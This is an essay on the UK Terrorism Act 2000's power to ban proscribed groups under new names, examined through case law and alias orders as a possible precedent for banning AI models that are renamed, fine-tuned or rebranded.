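# Banning AI models under new names: the alias power in the UK Terrorism Act 2000 as a precedent

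## What does it mean to ban something that can change its name?

Proscription is the British government's power to ban an organisation by adding its name to a list, Schedule 2 of the Terrorism Act 2000. Anyone who then belongs to the organisation or invites support for it commits a crime. A group can respond to a ban by changing its name, so the Act also lets a minister make an alias order (officially a "name change order"), which treats an unlisted name as another name for a listed group. The minister can also do this when the organisation using the unlisted name is "for all practical purposes the same" as the listed one. AI models can be renamed too, since a company can download a model, alter it a little or not at all, and sell it under a new name. A government that had banned the original by name would then have to say whether the ban still applied, and the alias power is one possible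 precedent for a rule to settle that question.

### How proscription works

The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, decides which organisations to ban, but the Northern Ireland Secretary decides for groups there. The minister must believe that the organisation is "concerned in terrorism", meaning that it commits terrorist acts, prepares for them, promotes or encourages them, or is otherwise concerned in them. The Act defines terrorism broadly, covering the use or threat of action that involves serious violence or serious damage to property, endangers life or public safety, or seriously disrupts an electronic system. The purpose must be both to influence a government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

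The minister may ban a group that meets that test but does not have to. The Home Office's policy paper *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* lists other factors the minister considers, such as the scale of the group's activities, its presence in the UK and the threat it poses to British people abroad. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the order before it takes effect, unless the minister declares the matter urgent. In February 2025 the list held 81 international organisations, plus 14 in Northern Ireland that earlier laws had banned.

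Listing a group punishes nobody by itself. It brings a set of offences into play, which people commit by what they do in relation to the group. The Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), a judgment on the ban of Palestine Action, a group that has damaged the property of defence companies, goes through most of them:

| Sections of the Act | What a person must not do | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
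| 11 | Belong to the organisation, or profess to belong | 14 years |
| 12 | Invite support for it; express a supportive opinion while reckless as to whether a listener will be encouraged to support it; arrange or address a meeting in its support | 14 years |
| 13 | Wear or display an article in public, or publish an image of one, in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion of membership or support | 6 months |
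| 15 to 18 | Raise, receive, provide, use or hold money or other property for its benefit | 14 years |

Some of these offences involve no violence. Section 13, the uniform offence, does not require proof that the person is a member. The ban on Palestine Action took effect on 5 July 2025, so displaying a placard supporting the group, which was lawful on 4 July, could be a crime the next day. By June 2026, according to the Court of Appeal, the criminal courts of England and Wales had more than 700 pending cases connected with the group. A lower court ruled the ban unlawful, the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court heard a further challenge in November 2026 and deferred its decision, as The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026) reported.

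If a minister adds a second name for a banned group, every offence in the table also applies to that name. People could then go to prison because the minister mistook a separate group for the banned one.

### What there is to ban in an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Most current models learn from data. This training sets their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. People can copy the weights like any other computer file. If the developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments and developers handle such releases, points out that nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Other developers keep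 the weights on their own machines and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers.

A law could therefore aim at the weights, at the hosted service that runs them, or at the product name. Each can come from a different company. In March 2026 Cursor, a coding tool from the American company Anysphere, launched a model called Composer 2. Within hours a developer had intercepted the program's traffic and found a model ID containing "kimi-k2p5", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a friendly reply, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot described an authorised commercial arrangement in which Cursor trained the model further and ran it on the platform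 of a third company, Fireworks AI.

Moonshot made the original weights, Cursor changed them and chose the name, and Fireworks supplied the machines. Suppose a government had banned "Kimi K2.5" the month before. Each of the three companies could have argued that the ban did not apply, because the product had a different name and different weights, and the company hosting it had neither made nor sold it.

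Several techniques produce this kind of distance between a model and its origin:

- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training. Composer 2 is an unusually heavy example.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation of the largest public library of models, gives the example of a model with two parents, InfinityRP-v1-7B and a version of Mistral 7B called Layla.
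- Compression makes a model smaller, by storing each weight less precisely or by deleting weights that contribute little (pruning). The uploader rakuten-junliu, in *RakutenAI 3.0 NVFP4*, tested a compressed copy of a Japanese company's model: it scored 95.0% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 94.4% for the less compressed version.
- Distillation trains one model on another model's outputs, without copying its weights. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of this in February 2026, alleging that they had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).
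- A rebranded API is a paid online service that answers with another developer's model under its own product name. A homework helper that forwards each question to somebody else's model and returns the answer under its own logo is one.

Fine-tuning, merging and compression all alter existing weights to produce a derivative model. A model's lineage is the chain of these alterations. A distilled model is trained using a teacher model but has none of the teacher's weights. A rebranded API offers an existing model under a new name.

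### Why names are a weak hold

People can obey a ban only if they can find out what it covers, which matters a great deal when the penalty is 14 years in prison. A published list of names makes this easy, because anyone can look up a group before joining it or giving it money. But a group's name is also the easiest thing about it to change.

The British Islamist group Al Muhajiroun is the standard example. It emerged in 1996, and its leader publicly disbanded it in 2004. That same year it re-formed as Al Ghurabaa and the Saved Sect, and the government banned it under those names in July 2006. Orders in 2010, 2011 and 2014 added nine more names, among them Islam4UK, Muslims Against Crusades and Al Muhajiroun itself. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Security Minister relating to Name Change Orders* (2026), a summary of a minister's letter to a parliamentary committee, records a July 2026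 order adding another name, the Islamic Thinkers Society.

Renaming a model takes a few keystrokes, whereas a group that changes its name needs its followers to learn where it has gone. The developer who had caught Composer 2 wrote, "At least rename the model ID," and if Cursor had done so, that particular clue would not have existed. Public libraries keep some record of lineage, but they depend on uploaders to supply it. On Hugging Face, the person who posts a model fills in a field naming its parent. An undated count by Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer* found 336,632 models there with a named parent and 550,293 without. Many in the larger group may have no parent to name, so the gap does not measure concealment, but it does mean that a regulator could not rely on a model's page to show its origins. The US House Committee on Homeland Security raised the same concern in November 2026,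 writing that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products".

A government could ban models by description instead of by name, forbidding any model that can do some dangerous thing. The ban would still apply after a model was renamed, but each user would have to work out whether a given model fits the description. A list of names exists to remove that uncertainty. An alias rule is a compromise that keeps the list and has officials add to it as names change.

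### Four cases

"The same thing under a new name" covers several different situations, and a rule that works for one may go wrong in another.

The simplest case is a pure rename, where only the label differs. One of the July 2026 orders looks like this kind of case. In it, the government recognised "Babbar Khalsa International" as another name for Babbar Khalsa, a group on the list since 2001. For models, the equivalent is an unaltered copy of the weights under a new name, or a rebranded API. Hardly anyone would want a ban to lapse here. The only difficulty is proving that the model is the same, which is much harder for an API because outsiders cannot inspect the weights behind it.

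A banned organisation can split into several successors. Al Muhajiroun returned under two names, and ministers later treated the pieces as a single organisation. They do not always do this. In November 2014 they gave a separate entry on the list to Ajnad Misr, an Egyptian group that the government believed to be a splinter of the banned Ansar Bayt al Maqdis. The analogy with models is loose here. When a group splits, its people and money are divided among the parts, and each part may be weaker than the whole. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a complete copy, and the original stays where it was. Such copying is also routine, while organisations split only occasionally.

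It is harder to decide whether a ban should cover a successor that has changed. Two North African jihadist groups merged in August 2013 to form Al Murabitun, and the British government banned the new group under its own name in April 2014. Cursor's Composer 2 is the obvious counterpart among AI models. Cursor's head of developer education said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor had a reason to stress its own contribution, and the figure doesn't measure how much of Kimi's behaviour survived. Cursor also built the next version, Composer 2.5, from Kimi's weights, training it further on code and then on simulated programming tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. With enough further training, a descendant presumably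 stops being the same model in any sense that should matter for a ban, but there is no agreed measure of how much is enough.

The last case is the namesake, an unrelated thing with the same name. By default, the Terrorism Act covers namesakes, because it bans any organisation operating under a listed name. Notes in Schedule 2 narrow this for particular entries. The note for Jemaah Islamiyah, for example, limits the ban to the south-east Asian organisation whose members Singapore arrested in December 2001. Models have namesakes too, some of them deliberate. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models such as GPT-5, often to customers who can't use the official services because of price or location. When the study began, it was unclear whether these services returned what the official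 ones would. If such a service gives a false model name, a ban based on names would catch the wrong model.

### Two questions, and a gap in the literature

Whether the alias power could serve as a precedent depends partly on whether its legal form can be borrowed. The Act sets up a list, a minister who can add names to it, a test of whether two groups are the same in substance, and a way to challenge the result. Parliament designed this system for groups of people. The offences would certainly not carry over as they stand, because they cover acts such as joining a group or wearing its uniform, which don't apply to a model. A ban on a model would more plausibly forbid distributing, hosting or using it. But the method of keeping the list up to date might carry over.

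Enforcing a ban also requires someone to show that the model behind a new name is the banned one or descends from it. Researchers look for a fingerprint, a measurable feature of a model's weights or answers that persists when the model is altered. For criminal purposes, a fingerprint test would need a very low false positive rate, the share of unrelated models that it wrongly reports as related. Even a perfect test of descent would not settle how much change should free a successor from the ban, and a well-drafted rule on that point would achieve little against a seller whose weights no one can examine.

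No one appears to have published a comparison between the alias power and a rule for AI models. Web searches could have missed a preprint or a forum post, so the idea is best treated as an argument to test rather than an established position. The closest work found is about people who organise online. *UK Terrorgram proscription useful but limited tool to combat online network*, by the extremism research group ISD, assesses the UK's ban on Terrorgram, a loose network of white supremacist channels on the messaging service Telegram. ISD, which had mapped 208 such channels in 2020, considered the ban a powerful tool against propaganda but warned that influential figures in less conspicuous private channels could still escape attention. The UK has therefore already applied proscription to a network without clear boundaries, although Terrorgram, unlike a model, still had members to prosecute.

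## How does the Terrorism Act reach a banned group under a new name?

Section 3 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* gives the government four ways to connect a group with the list of banned organisations. The group may be on the list, it may share a name with a listed organisation, or a minister may have made an alias order. If none of these applies, a prosecutor may prove in court that the group is a listed organisation under a new name. The comparison with AI models depends on who decides in each case and what they have to decide.

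### The list and the same-name rule

Under the basic rule in section 3(1)(a), an organisation is banned if it is listed in Schedule 2. The minister adds organisations to the list by order under section 3(3).

Section 3(1)(b) automatically bans any organisation that operates under the same name as a listed one, even if the two have nothing else in common. It follows earlier emergency laws for Northern Ireland, which covered any organisation that "passes under a name" on their list, whatever its relationship to others of that name. Rival republican factions each claimed to be the IRA, and this wording meant prosecutors did not have to prove which faction a defendant belonged to.

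Under section 3(2), the rule does not apply to any entry that has a note. Besides the note for Jemaah Islamiyah, Schedule 2 now has one that limits the entry for Palestine Action to the organisation based in the United Kingdom. Another identifies The Orange Volunteers, a Northern Irish group, by a statement that appeared in its name on 14 October 1998. In other entries, the drafters distinguished groups with similar names by including a place, as in "Ansar al Sharia – Tunisia" and "Ansar al-Sharia-Benghazi". A British group, Minbar Ansar Deen, is also called "Ansar Al Sharia UK", and the Home Office's *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* describes it as unrelated to the Ansar al-Sharia groups in other countries.

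The same-name rule covers an unrelated group that adopts a banned group's name, but it does not cover the original members once they drop that name.

### What Parliament added in 2006

Parliament dealt with renaming in section 22 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which added subsections (6) to (9) to section 3 of the 2000 Act from 13 April 2006. According to the 2006 Act's explanatory notes, the change was meant to cover two situations. An organisation may be the same as a listed one but operate under a different name, or a listed organisation may use several names, only some of which are in the Schedule.

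Section 3(6) lets the minister make an alias order on the basis of either of two beliefs. The first, in paragraph (a), is that a listed organisation is operating "wholly or partly" under an unlisted name, so the organisation need not have given up its old one. The first alias order, made in the summer of 2006, concerned the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a Kurdish separatist group. The group had renamed itself KADEK and then Kongra Gele Kurdistan, while parts of the movement went on using the initials PKK.

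Paragraph (b) applies when the minister believes that an organisation using the unlisted name is "otherwise for all practical purposes the same" as a listed one (for short, "the same in substance"). The word "otherwise" suggests that Parliament meant this paragraph for cases that (a) would miss. Suppose the members of a banned group dissolve it and set up a new body with the same leaders and aims. It would be odd to say that the old organisation is operating under the new name, because it no longer exists. Paragraph (b) avoids this problem because it requires only that the new body be the same in substance as the old one.

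In another respect, paragraph (a) is the wider of the two. If a banned group runs some of its meetings through a student society that also has innocent members, the group is operating partly under the society's name. That seems to be enough for (a), although few people would call the society and the group the same in substance.

Under section 3(7), an order makes the Act apply as if the Schedule also listed the organisation under the extra name, but only to acts that occur while the order is in force and the organisation remains on the list. The order on Muslims Against Crusades took effect on 11 November 2011, so it could not criminalise anything done on 10 November. If ministers removed the PKK from the Schedule, KADEK would stop being a banned name at the same time, without a separate order.

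The words "as if" may also make the same-name rule apply to aliases. Islamic Path has been an alias of the British group Al Ghurabaa since 2010. If the Act treats Islamic Path as a listed name, then, read literally, it also bans any unrelated organisation with that name. A note in the Schedule could presumably prevent this, but the entry for Al Ghurabaa has none.

Under section 3(8) the minister can revoke an alias order at any time or remove a single name from it. In May 2017 an order listed Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian Islamist group, as another name for Al-Qa'ida. The minister made an order revoking this on 17 October 2025 and laid it before Parliament three days later, according to UK Parliament's legislation log, *Proscribed Organisations (Name Change) (Revocation) Order 2025 Work package* (2025). The update history of *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* shows that the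 name no longer counts as an alias. Al-Qa'ida itself stayed on the list of banned groups.

### Proof in court without an order

Under section 3(9), the alias power does not stop anyone from proving in court that an organisation is the same as a listed one, whatever it calls itself. The government therefore doesn't need an alias order to reach a renamed group. Alias orders did not yet exist in 2005, when the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *R v Z* that the Schedule's entry for the Irish Republican Army covered the Real IRA.

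The order changes who decides whether the two groups are the same, and when. Without an order, the prosecutor has to prove that they are, to the criminal standard, at each trial. People who joined under the new name find out whether the ban covered them only when a jury returns its verdict. With an order in force, the minister's belief that the groups are the same has already settled the question. As section 3(7) is worded, the prosecutor then needs to show only that the defendant committed one of the offences in relation to an organisation using the alias. This warns the public more clearly and leaves the defendant much less to contest.

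The standard of sameness may also differ. Section 3(9) refers to proof that an organisation "is the same" as a listed one, and only section 3(6)(b) uses the phrase "for all practical purposes". The Home Office's published list nevertheless describes the prosecutor's task in the looser terms. The difference does not matter when a group has only changed its name, but it could decide the case of a successor that has kept most, but not all, of the original's members and aims.

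### How the two procedures differ

Section 123 of the Act sets Parliament's procedure for each kind of order. Both Houses must approve a draft of any order that lists a new group before the minister can make it. UK Parliament's log of the July 2025 order that banned Palestine Action and two other groups shows the sequence. The Lords debated the draft on 3 July and considered a motion that objected to the order but could not block it. The minister made the order on 4 July, and it took effect on 5 July.

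The minister makes an alias order and then lays it before Parliament. The order stands unless either House votes to annul it. This is called the negative procedure, and it also applies to revoking an alias order. Taking a group off the list, however, follows the affirmative procedure, which requires both Houses to vote in favour.

The order of July 2026 followed this pattern. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of a letter dated 3 July, the Security Minister, Dame Angela Eagle, announced three alias orders for that day. UK Parliament's *Proscribed Organisations (Name Changes) Order 2026 Work package* (2026) instead shows a single order, which the minister made on 2 July and laid before Parliament on 6 July. It took effect on 7 July. The Lords committee that examines such orders considered it on 21 July, two weeks after it became law, and made no comment. The period for objections ran until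 16 October because it pauses when both Houses are away. The alias order laid on 26 February 2025 had the ordinary 40 days.

By convention, ministers lay an order under the negative procedure at least 21 days before it takes effect. They followed this at first, laying the 2006 order four weeks ahead, and the Home Secretary signed the 2009 order four weeks before it took effect. The gap shrank to three days in January 2010 and to one day in November 2011, and one day has been usual since. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Proscribed Organisations (Name Changes) Order 2010* (2010), the Home Office argued that any delay would alert the group, whose members would probably act to get around the law before the order took effect. Its memorandum for the June 2014 order repeats the argument almost word for word.

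That worry is reasonable for a group that has already changed its name several times, but it applies equally to a new listing, where the government has to give notice because the draft is public before Parliament votes. The government used both procedures in one week of February 2020. According to its news story *Order to proscribe far-right terrorist group comes into force*, on the Monday it laid a draft order to ban Sonnenkrieg Division, a white supremacist group, and an alias order for System Resistance Network, another name for the neo-Nazi group National Action. The alias order took effect on the Tuesday and the ban on the Friday, after Parliament had approved it.

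The alias procedure was therefore only three days faster, even though it skips the vote. The urgent route for listings also skips the prior vote, but under section 123(5) the order lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it. An alias order stays in force if Parliament does nothing, which is probably a bigger difference between the procedures than speed.

Orders under the alias power also involve less paperwork. For the 2010 and 2014 orders, the Home Office consulted nobody and prepared no impact assessment. It also gave no statement on human rights, because the negative procedure does not require one.

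### The orders so far

Ministers made fifteen alias orders between 2006 and July 2026, adding about thirty names. Each order is titled *Proscribed Organisations (Name Change) Order*, or a close variant, with its year. Nine cite section 3(6)(a) as their ground: those of 2006, 2009, 2010, 2011, July 2013, October 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2020.

| In force | Names added | Listed group | Ground in section 3(6) |
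|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2006 | KADEK; Kongra Gele Kurdistan | PKK | (a) |
| 2 April 2009 | Jama'at ud Da'wa | Lashkar e Tayyaba | (a) |
| 14 January 2010 | Al Muhajiroun; Call to Submission; Islam4UK; Islamic Path; London School of Sharia | Al Ghurabaa and The Saved Sect | (a) |
| 11 November 2011 | Muslims Against Crusades | Al Ghurabaa and The Saved Sect | (a) |
| 19 July 2013 | al-Nusrah Front; Jabhat al-Nusrah li-ahl al Sham | Al-Qa'ida | (a) |
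| 29 October 2013 | Ahle Sunnat wal Jamaat | Lashkar-e Jhangvi and Sipah-e Sahaba Pakistan | (a) |
| 27 June 2014 | Need4Khilafah; the Shariah Project; Islamic Dawah Association | Al Ghurabaa and The Saved Sect | Unconfirmed |
| 20 August 2014 | Islamic State (Dawlat al Islamiya) | Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) | Unconfirmed |
| 9 December 2016 | Jabhat Fatah al-Sham | Al-Qa'ida | (a) |
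| 3 May 2017 | Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (revoked 2025) | Al-Qa'ida | Unconfirmed |
| 29 September 2017 | Scottish Dawn; NS131 | National Action | Unconfirmed |
| 26 February 2019 | Four versions of the group's own name | DHKP-C, a Turkish Marxist group | (a) |
| 26 February 2019 (same order) | Three versions of "Khalid ibn-Walid Army" | ISIL | (a) |
| 25 February 2020 | System Resistance Network | National Action | (a) |
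| 27 February 2025 | Majeed Brigade | Baluchistan Liberation Army | Unconfirmed |
| 7 July 2026 | Islamic Thinkers Society | Al Ghurabaa | Unconfirmed |
| 7 July 2026 (same order) | The Resistance Front | Lashkar e Tayyaba | Unconfirmed |
| 7 July 2026 (same order) | Babbar Khalsa International | Babbar Khalsa | Unconfirmed |

At most six of the fifteen orders, then, can rest on the words "for all practical purposes the same", the part of the power that looks most useful for altered AI models. Ministers have mostly said instead that the listed group still exists and is using another name.

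Four of the orders attach a name to two entries in the Schedule. The 2010 and June 2014 orders make each new name another name for "both" Al Ghurabaa and The Saved Sect, which they call organisations, in the plural. The Home Office's memoranda for the same two orders refer to one organisation with several names. The October 2013 order treats Lashkar-e Jhangvi and Sipah-e Sahaba Pakistan as a single organisation that the Schedule lists twice, even though the Home Office's published list calls Lashkar-e Jhangvi a splinter group. The difference doesn't matter to a prosecutor, because the ban covers the alias either way, but it shows that ministers can make an alias order without settling exactly how many organisations they are dealing with.

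One of the four names that the 2019 order added for DHKP-C differs from the listed name only in the position of an apostrophe, "People's" instead of "Peoples'". Presumably the Home Office wanted to avoid arguing in court about whether the two were the same name.

An alias order does not change the text of Schedule 2, so Islam4UK does not appear there. The April 2024 version of the Schedule on the government's legislation website mentions alias orders only in its annotations, which list twelve and omit the 2019 order. The Home Office's list includes the aliases, so it is the more practical place to check.

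Ministers sometimes add a second name to the Schedule itself, using the listing power, which requires a vote. They did this in 2020 for two names connected with the PKK. One of them, Teyre Azadiye Kurdistan, had been listed separately since 2006, and the amendment moved it into the PKK's entry. In 2021 they listed the American neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division together with National Socialist Order, the name it had adopted after claiming to disband. Listing both names is simpler when a group has changed its name before the government bans it.

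### Identity in place of danger

A listing order and an alias order begin with different statements by the minister. In the *Terrorism Act 2000 (Proscribed Organisations) (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2012* (2012), which banned the Nigerian Islamist group Ansaru, the minister states a belief that the group is concerned in terrorism and records that each House approved the draft. In the alias order of 2010, the minister states only that listed organisations are operating under unlisted names, and does not say what anyone did under those names.

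Theresa May, then Home Secretary, banned Muslims Against Crusades as "simply another name for an organisation already proscribed". In the government's news story *Terror organisation proscribed* (2011), she said that organisation had been banned in 2006 for glorifying terrorism. Provided that Muslims Against Crusades was the same organisation, the 2006 finding covered it, and she did not need to make a new finding that it had glorified terrorism.

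The central feature of the alias power is that the government needs to find only that a group using a new name is the banned group, without finding again that it is dangerous. There is good reason for this, because a new name has no record of its own. If the government had to wait for one to build up, a banned group could escape the ban for a while whenever it liked by renaming itself. By the same reasoning, a regulator could test an AI model once, ban it, and afterwards have to show only that a product under another name was that model.

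The drawback is that the original finding may be old. The 2026 order relies on the March 2001 listings of Lashkar e Tayyaba and Babbar Khalsa, and the text of section 3(6) does not require the minister to ask whether a listed group still meets the test. Ministers may still offer recent evidence. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, Eagle's letter mentions that The Resistance Front claimed responsibility for the 2025 attack at Pahalgam.

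A group can also stop being part of the organisation whose listing covered it. Until 2014 the government regarded ISIL as banned because it was part of Al-Qa'ida. In February of that year Al-Qa'ida's leaders publicly cut ties with ISIL, and the old finding no longer clearly applied. Ministers went back to the listing procedure and gave ISIL its own entry in June. Two months later they used the alias power again to add the name "Islamic State" to that entry.

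## How have courts and ministers decided that two groups are the same?

The Terrorism Act does not define when two organisations are the same or list factors for ministers and juries to weigh. Ministers who make alias orders usually state their belief in a sentence, and juries give no reasons at all, so the only guide to what sameness means in practice is a few cases. Courts decided three of the four most useful cases discussed here and ministers decided the other, and they did not all ask the same question.

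### The Real IRA and the meaning of a name

In 2004 four men from County Tyrone stood trial in Belfast for belonging to the Real IRA. Parliament had listed "The Irish Republican Army" but not the Real IRA in the original *Schedule 2 Proscribed Organisations*, so the men had committed a crime only if that entry covered their group.

The Real IRA emerged from two successive splits in the IRA. In about 1969 the IRA divided into the Official IRA, which declared a ceasefire in 1972, and the Provisional IRA, which went on fighting. The Provisionals declared ceasefires in 1994 and 1997. Dissidents then broke away, called themselves the "Real" IRA and announced that the ceasefire was over. In August 1998 they bombed the town of Omagh, killing 29 people and two unborn children.

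The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland's *The Queen v Z* (2004) sets out how the trial judge, Mr Justice Girvan, compared the IRA and the Real IRA. He thought an organisation consists of members with a common purpose and some direction towards it, much like a criminal conspiracy. Members of the IRA had signed up to a ceasefire while members of the Real IRA were still fighting, so he did not consider them part of the same enterprise. He tested this by imagining a man who joined the Real IRA after the ceasefire to continue the violence. The man might believe he had joined the genuine IRA, but it would be difficult to call him a member of the organisation that had stopped fighting. Ministers had also distinguished the two groups, naming the Real IRA separately under a 1998 law on the early release of prisoners, which excluded supporters of groups that were not on ceasefire. Girvan acquitted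 the men of membership on 26 May 2004.

The defence barrister accepted that the Real IRA was a terrorist organisation and deserved a ban, and argued only that ministers had failed to impose one. Two days before the acquittals, a Dublin court had sentenced the group's former director of operations, Liam Campbell, to eight years for belonging to an organisation "styling itself" the IRA, according to The Irish Times' *UK concern after judge rules 'Real IRA' not an illegal group*. Hansard's *HC Deb 28 May 2004 vol 422 c138W* (2004) records that a minister told the Commons the government considered the Real IRA to have been banned all along. The Attorney General asked the appeal judges to rule on the point of law, a procedure that left the acquittals in place.

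The judges ruled on 30 June that the Real IRA was banned. They based this on what Parliament had meant by "The Irish Republican Army", not on a comparison of the groups. Since the 1969 split, governments had used that one entry to ban both the Officials and the Provisionals, although the two were separate and one had stopped fighting, so the entry had long worked as an umbrella term. Parliament also knew about the Real IRA when it passed the Act, less than two years after the Omagh bombing, and the judges found it inconceivable that Parliament had meant to leave the group out.

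The 1998 law did not change their view. It required ministers to tell the factions apart when deciding which prisoners could go free early, but ministers did not need to do so when deciding which groups to ban. The same two groups could therefore be separate under one law and a single organisation under another.

Parliament separately listed the Continuity Army Council, the leadership of another faction, the Continuity IRA. That entry in the Schedule is hard to explain if "The Irish Republican Army" already covered every faction. Perhaps the drafters included it because the Council's name, unlike the Real IRA's, does not contain the words "Irish Republican Army".

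Even if they were wrong about the umbrella term, the judges would still have held that the Real IRA was banned because it operated "under the same name" as the IRA. The defence had argued that courts should read a criminal statute strictly, so that "same" meant identical, and that the group had added "Real" to set itself apart. The judges replied that "same" can also mean similar, and that the new name contained all the essential elements of the old one. Paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland tended to splinter and re-form under similar names, often too quickly for ministers to list each one. On this view, it was a mistake to compare how the groups operated. A splinter group engaged in terrorism under a broadly similar name was banned, even if it was pursuing what Girvan had called "a different course of criminal activity".

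The House of Lords dismissed the defence's appeal on 19 May 2005. LCCSA's *R v Z (2005)* (2005), a note by a London solicitors' association, reports the ruling that the Real IRA was a proscribed organisation, so belonging to it was an offence. According to Casemine's *Comprehensive Commentary on R v. Z ([2005] 3 All ER 95)*, the Lords treated the entry as an umbrella term, relying on the history of the factions and on the Act's broad definition of an organisation, which includes any "association or combination of persons".

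*R v Z* is the highest authority on whether a listing covers a group with another name, but nobody in the case had to prove that the Real IRA resembled the IRA. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland declined to decide whether the two were alike because neither it nor the trial judge had heard evidence on that question. Judges in the Republic of Ireland did rely on such evidence in a 2003 appeal, *DPP v Campbell*. A detective superintendent had testified that the defendant's group had a "structure style and philosophy exactly the same" as every earlier organisation calling itself the IRA. The Irish government had banned the IRA in 1939, nearly sixty years before the Real IRA existed.

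The British ruling is therefore of limited help with a group whose name has never covered rival factions, as is true of nearly every other group on the list. It does show that the wording of the original entry matters a great deal. A government that banned the AI model Kimi K2.5 could mean one particular set of weights, or that set and everything anyone later makes from it. It would do better to say which it means when it imposes the ban than to leave a court to guess.

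### NS131 as a continuation of National Action

Alex Davies dropped his group's name altogether, whereas the group in the IRA cases kept most of a famous one. He and Ben Raymond founded the neo-Nazi group National Action in 2013, and the government banned it in December 2016, after it openly celebrated the murder of the MP Jo Cox. Davies then helped develop the Southern Activist Network, according to Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Alex Davies convicted of membership of neo-Nazi terrorist group, National Action* (2022). He later renamed it NS131, short for National Socialist Anti-Capitalist Action, with the digits standing for the letters A, C and A.

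At his trial at Winchester Crown Court in 2022, the prosecution called NS131 a "continuity faction" of National Action, as The Independent's *Founder of banned fascist group set up continuity faction, court hears* reported. Press accounts of the trial mention several points of comparison:

- Davies had founded both groups, and he recruited for the new one.
- NS131 had many former members of National Action, according to Collins (2022), in *Finally Jailed*, an account by the campaign group Hope not Hate.
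- The new group used similar symbols and a similar style, which Collins also describes.
- It held the same racist and neo-Nazi views.
- It covered the south of the country, as one of several regional factions into which National Action had divided in order to get around the ban, according to ITV News' *National Action* (2022).
- Davies had treated the ban as an "obstacle to overcome", as the prosecution put it in an opening speech that The Independent covered.

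Shared views, symbols and members are weaker evidence that two groups are the same. Any two neo-Nazi groups will have similar views and probably similar symbols, and in a movement as small as Britain's they may well have members in common. A new structure would normally suggest a new organisation, but if National Action's leaders split it up to evade the ban, the change is evidence that the group still existed. The prosecution therefore relied heavily on showing what Davies was trying to do.

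Davies argued in his defence that NS131 was a new group. The jury deliberated for more than fourteen hours and convicted him of belonging to National Action by a majority of eleven to one, according to The Independent's *National Action founder Alex Davies convicted...* By Collins's count, he was the nineteenth person convicted of membership of National Action and its continuity groups. The judge sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison and another year on licence. In 2023 the Court of Appeal reduced the prison term to seven years, partly because of his poor health and the long delay between his arrest and his sentence, according to Casemine's *Refining Sentencing for Extremist Organisation Membership*.

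The dates of the charge show that the prosecution did not need an alias order. The charge covered 17 December 2016 to 27 September 2017, according to the Crown Prosecution Service notice *Co-founder of right-wing terror group convicted* (2022). That period began the day after the ban on National Action took effect and ended two days before NS131 became a banned name. The prosecution therefore had to prove to a jury that Davies still belonged to National Action, whatever he was calling it, which section 3(9) allows without an alias order.

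The verdict is slightly weaker evidence about NS131 than it looks, because the charge also covered the five months between the ban and May 2017, when Davies set up the group. In principle, a juror could have convicted him for what he did in those months without deciding whether the two groups were the same. The sentencing judge, Mark Dennis, was satisfied that Davies and his associates had been "trying to disguise the continued existence of the organization in defiance of the ban", according to JNS's *British neo-Nazi sentenced for role in outlawed group*. He was describing one organisation in disguise, whereas Girvan had asked how far two organisations resembled each other.

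### The Islamic Thinkers Society and a merger

National Action and NS131 shared a founder from the start. The Islamic Thinkers Society (ITS) began as a separate group based in the United States, with links in Canada, so in the case against Anjem Choudary, a veteran British Islamist, prosecutors had to show that two organisations had become one.

In July 2024, a jury at Woolwich Crown Court convicted Choudary of directing Al-Muhajiroun and supporting ITS. It convicted his follower Khaled Hussein, who lived in Canada, of belonging to ITS. The Court of Appeal's *R v Anjem Choudary & Anor* (2026) explains why the charges needed different proof. Directing a terrorist organisation is an offence under section 56 of the Act whether or not the organisation is banned, so the prosecution had to show what Al-Muhajiroun's members had done. For support and membership, it had to show only that the organisation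 was banned.

ITS was not on the list in 2024, under its own name or as an alias, but the charges against Choudary and Hussein named it. The prosecution said that ITS was an "alter ego" of Al-Muhajiroun, which was banned, and that between June 2022 and July 2023 supporting or joining one was indistinguishable from supporting or joining the other. The jury could not properly have convicted anyone over ITS without accepting that it and Al-Muhajiroun were the same, so these verdicts are clearer evidence than the one against Davies, whose charge named the banned group itself.

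Prosecutors conceded that the two had once been separate, and argued that they had since united. They had evidence of several kinds:

- ITS had historical links with Al-Muhajiroun and the same ideology and aims, including a caliphate under sharia law.
- It recognised two leaders of Al-Muhajiroun as leaders of its own: Omar Bakri Mohammed, the founder, and Choudary.
- From 2022 Choudary addressed its online meetings to encourage support for Al-Muhajiroun.
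- Undercover officers in the United States had recorded many of its classes and lectures.
- Hussein told an undercover officer that he was responsible for a blog and a magazine for Choudary.

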